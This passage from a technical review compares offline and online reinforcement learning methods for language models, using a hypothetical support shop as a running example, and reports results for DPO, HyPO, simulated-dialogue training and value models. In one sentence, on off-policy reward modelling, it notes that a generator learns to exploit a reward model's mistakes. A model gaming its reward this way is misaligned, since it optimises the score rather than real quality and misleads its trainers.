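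In RLHF, the penalty is computed on replies that the generator has just written, so a policy like this would produce the third reply in 39% of samples and be penalized heavily for it. The penalty would still be finite, because a real language model gives every reply some probability. If the reference model wrote the third reply once in a billion attempts, that reply would add about 8 to the KL divergence, and so 0.8 to the penalty at $\beta = 10$.

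Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the coverage ratio to stay below a limit for every possible policy. If the reward model's outputs are bounded, RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This requirement is weaker but still demanding. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 10$, the divergence can be as high as 20, and a policy within that range can still make some replies vastly more likely than the reference model does. They suspect that covering only the best policy would not be enough for RLHF, because the KL penalty is too weak.

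Their own method, HyPO, adds the penalty to DPO. It trains on the old pairs and also has the generator write new replies, which it uses only to measure the divergence. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with training pairs written mostly by language models and compared by people. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
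| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

PPO, which also uses a reward model to score its fresh replies, still had a higher win rate than HyPO. In a general chat experiment, DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

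Unscored samples can show that the generator's output has changed, but not whether it has improved. Moving away from the data is sometimes correct. Song and colleagues describe three replies with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where only the first two appear in the data. If people prefer the second to the first, training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and the unseen third reply gains the most probability. Starting from equal probabilities, moving one unit of weight raises the third reply from 33% to 67%, while both replies in the data become less likely. This is the right result if the third reply is the best and an extrapolation error if it isn't, and finding out which requires a new judgment of that reply.

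### Reusing old judgments

RLHF's reward model has its own distribution shift. It learns from replies that an early version of the generator wrote, then scores replies from later versions. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct this without new judgments. They pause training, retrain the reward model on the old pairs, and give more weight to pairs that the current generator would be likelier to write:

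$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_1(y_1)\,\pi_1(y_2)}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two replies in a pair, $\pi$ is the current generator and $\pi_1$ is the early version. Training then continues with the new reward model, and the cycle can repeat.

In the main tests, a large reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results in place of the human judges. After three stages, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter generator beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO and 43.7% for DPO. On chatbot replies the gains over PPO were smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% for one model and from 66.1% to 69.5% for another.

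The reweighting may explain little of this. Because the weights vary widely, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. At each new stage, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest generator instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Retraining might also help because a new reward model makes different mistakes from the old one, which the generator has learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the comparison did not include it.

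The shop could not compute these weights exactly, because its staff's probabilities are unknown. Even with the right weights, it could not tell from old judgments how good a reply is if it resembles nothing in the old pairs.

### Changing some of the words

Another compromise is to keep part of a logged text and let the generator replace the rest. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this at random, replacing each token with a probability of 40% in its main tests. The method puts a blank in each chosen position, and the model predicts all the blanks at once, so it can draw 64 versions from a single run of the network. Generating 64 summaries of 56 tokens one token at a time would take 3,584 runs, by the paper's count. An automatic measure scores each version, and training favours the replacements that scored well.

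On news articles, semi-offline training raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, from 41.9 to 45.4. GOLD, which trained only on the human summaries, reached 42.3, and an online method that wrote several complete summaries per article reached 45.0. In a speed test on 8,000 dialogues, semi-offline training took 9 minutes and the online method took 136 minutes.

The researchers had a language model write several candidate summaries for each article and kept one as the generator's starting text. Starting from the worst candidate worked better than starting from the best, with a ROUGE-L of 45.4 against 43.8, perhaps because a random change is more likely to improve a bad summary. In two further tests, the generator started from the dataset's own reference text. A factual accuracy score for news summaries rose from 15.6 to 18.3, and the predicted click rate for advertisements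 rose from 0.200 to 0.209.

The blanks are filled independently, which can produce broken text. In one example, a run of blanks became "Thursday morning and will will be stay Friday Friday". The logged words after a blank were also written to follow the original text, not the replacement. Chen and colleagues point out that the model learns from low rewards to avoid such breaks, and that when in use, it writes one token at a time as normal.

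This problem is more serious in a chat because the customer's logged answer still responds to the original message. The rewritten logs in *GPT-Critic* had the same mismatch. The shop also has no program that can score the altered chat.

### Letting a language model play the customer

A language model can write the customer's new answer too. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used no human conversations. GPT-3.5 first generated descriptions of a range of customers, such as travellers with different budgets and tastes. It then wrote whole conversations, following instructions about who the customer was and whether the conversation should succeed. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model on these conversations with implicit language Q-learning.

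Twelve people talked to this model and to GPT-3.5 itself, which had instructions to ask about their needs. They rated their satisfaction with the small model at 4.2 out of 5 as a teacher and 4.1 as a travel agent, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 tended to ask many questions at once, while the small model asked them one at a time.

The same twelve people also compared training methods by rating conversations that started from difficult situations. The model trained with Q-learning scored 3.7 for satisfaction as a teacher, against 1.8 for imitation and 1.6 for imitating only the successes. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers played the difficult customers and chose situations that the training data did not represent well.

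In real chats the outcome depends on what both sides do. Here the outcome was set before GPT-3.5 wrote the conversation, so the rewards reflect how GPT-3.5 portrays successful conversations. Its customers were also too easy to understand, often stating their preferences unprompted, so the method has GPT-3.5 revise the conversations to make the customers less forthcoming. In a test with 50 simulated travellers, GPT-3.5 found the right activity 82% of the time and the small model 86%. Hong and colleagues explain that the simulated travellers stated their wishes plainly, whereas real people are often vague.

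Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, started with 1,017 human conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to a charity. Given a finished conversation, a language model suggested a better message at some point in it, which is easier once the other person's reaction is known. A second model then wrote the rest of the conversation, and a third estimated the donation. The new conversations brought the dataset to five times its original size, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it with implicit language Q-learning.

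The researchers trained the second model on the human conversations because language models without this training wrote "overly agreeable" donors. They also trained a version on the least successful quarter of the conversations to produce some stubborn donors.

| Method | Average donation, real people | Average donation, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten human conversations, Q-learning | $0.57 | $0.85 |
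| Conversations invented by GPT-3.5, Q-learning | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Rewritten human conversations, imitating the best quarter | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Original human conversations, imitating the best quarter | $0.31 | $0.42 |

The advantage is clear only in simulation. In the human study, fifteen people held nine conversations each, spread over all the methods. The best method led by 5 cents, but donations under it had a standard deviation of $0.75, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap was wider in simulation because half of the simulated donors were unfriendly, and their method deals best with sceptics. But GPT-3.5 played those donors, and real sceptics may be harder to persuade.

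Simulated chats fill gaps in the logs with assumptions about people that are built into the simulator. Suppose the shop has 10 real chats with a certain reply, half of them solved, and adds 40 simulated ones in which an agreeable customer reports success 90% of the time. The combined success rate is 82%. Adding more simulated chats would make the estimate more precise but move it closer to 90%, even though the true rate may be 50%. The ranking of replies would stay the same if the simulator inflated every reply's success rate equally, but it probably inflates some more than others. For instance, a simulated customer never tires of long questions, so replies that ask them would look better than they should.

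The shop would also have trouble scoring its simulated chats. Its only signal is success or failure, and the 2024 paper warns that language models may be poor at estimating rewards in that case.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Math problems avoid both difficulties, because they involve no customer and a program can check the answer. The model can also try the same problem many times, which Manvi and colleagues used to train a more accurate value model.

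Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each problem in a large collection, and each was marked right or wrong. The value model began as a copy of the same language model and learned by outcome regression. To predict whether an unfinished solution will end up right, it takes as input the other solutions to that problem and their marks. The average mark is a good estimate of the value at the start of a solution, and the other solutions show what a right answer looks like and where the language model tends to go wrong.

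The value model's input must leave out the solution being evaluated and its mark. When the input included both, the model learned to repeat the mark. Its training loss fell to zero, but its values no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones.

To measure accuracy, they stopped 16 solutions at nine points each and had the model finish each one eight times. The average mark served as the true value:

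| Part of the solution | Squared error, ordinary value model | Squared error, with other attempts as input |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle of a solution, the ordinary value model did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, whose squared error can never exceed 0.25. Up to 0.03 of each measured error comes from averaging only eight completions. Each doubling of the number of attempts cut the prediction loss by about 10%.

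The researchers then used these values to train the original model with PPO, which computes each token's advantage as

$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge t} \lambda^{\ell - t}\big(r_\ell + V(s_{\ell+1}) - V(s_\ell)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the calculation looks. With $\lambda = 1$, the values in between cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. With $\lambda = 0$, it is only the change in value from one token to the next.

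Suppose a partial solution has a value of 0.6. The next step is a mistake that lowers the value to 0.2, the step after that corrects the mistake and raises the value to 0.9, and the final answer is right, which earns a reward of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the mistake gets an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training makes it more likely. With $\lambda = 0$, the mistake gets −0.4 and the correction gets 0.7. GRPO, which scores whole solutions and has no value model, gives the mistake and the correction the same credit.

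All the methods trained on 1,024 fresh solutions, and fine-tuning on successes also used the whole offline dataset. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 | 80.89 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 13.02 | 72.45 | 47.81 | 81.41 |
| DPO | 14.53 | 73.20 | 46.71 | 82.61 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 | 84.95 |
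| PPO, ordinary values, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 | 83.76 |
| PPO, ordinary values, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 | 80.38 |
| PPO, values from other attempts, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 | 83.53 |
| PPO, values from other attempts, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 | 86.85 |

Relying wholly on the value model was among the worst choices with ordinary values but the best with the improved ones. This is strong evidence that values learned offline can guide training token by token if they are accurate enough. The lead over GRPO on AIME is only about three problems out of 30, but the other tests also show a lead.

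The experiment was an easy case for offline learning, though. The offline solutions came from the same model that the researchers then trained, so the distribution shift was small. They trained the value model once and computed its values for the 1,024 solutions once, so it never had to score text from a generator that had changed much. The value model also drew on a group of other marked attempts at each problem, so the method used more data than the 1,024 solutions. Manvi and colleagues tested one small model on mathematics with right or wrong answers, and they leave larger models, other rewards and repeated rounds of training to future work.

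### Could people supply the other attempts?

Human text contains many attempts at some prompts. Thousands of students answer the same exam question, and hundreds of people may reply to one Reddit post. The shop's customers often open with nearly the same complaint, but they are different people and their conversations soon diverge.

Human attempts could show the value model what a good answer looks like, but not how the generator tends to continue. Manvi and colleagues tested something similar by giving a value model the correct answer in place of the other attempts. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with those of the full method, compared with 0.57 for a value model given neither the answer nor the attempts. So information about what counts as success helps, but some of the benefit comes from the same generator's other attempts.

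The attempts must also be independent. Students sit an exam separately, but people on Reddit read one another's comments, and a later comment may quote an earlier one or mention how popular it was. A value model with the later comment as input could use it to predict the earlier comment's outcome, much as it used the mark when its input included that.

For the shop, the most useful neighbouring chats might be those from the same hour. If a dozen other customers have just reported dead routers, the cause is probably an outage. The staff could see the outage on their status page, but the generator has no access to that information. Nobody has yet tested whether a value model can use neighbouring chats this way.

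### Value models that keep learning

A generator that trains for long enough will produce text unlike the text its value model learned from. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a value model from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it, and used its estimates as the only reward for further training. The generator at first did better than one trained on real marks, then lost the gain. Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 gave results as good as training on real marks, for solutions of up to 5,120 tokens.

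Most other recent work therefore updates the value model as the generator changes. *S3AC* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a value model for a 35-billion-parameter model. A value model first trained on solutions from several generators was more accurate early in online training, and the generator learned faster and finished with better results. The gap in accuracy narrowed as the other value model trained on fresh text. The two value models also trained on different amounts of data, so the variety of generators may not explain the whole difference.

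*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that training a value model in advance is not enough if the model itself is limited. With an ordinary pretrained value model, an 8-billion-parameter generator did better than GRPO early on but finished only slightly better. With a value model that writes out text before giving an estimate, the advantage over GRPO kept growing. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which an ordinary value model's estimate fell after a step that made success more likely, or rose after a step that made it less likely.

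Another option is to describe the current generator to the value model instead of retraining it. *$V_0$* (2026) does this with a list of earlier prompts and how well the generator did on them, so one fixed value model can serve many generators. But it predicts success from the prompt alone, before the generator produces any tokens, so it can't guide the choice of the next token.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, go furthest and train no value model offline. They argue that old value estimates can mislead a policy that is changing quickly, so they keep only the policy from offline training and give a new value model a short warm-up on fresh experience. The shop could do the same by fine-tuning a generator on its solved chats and learning values only from live ones. This would avoid carrying over wrong value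 estimates for tokens the staff never typed, but real customers would have to talk to the generator before it had any values to guide its replies.
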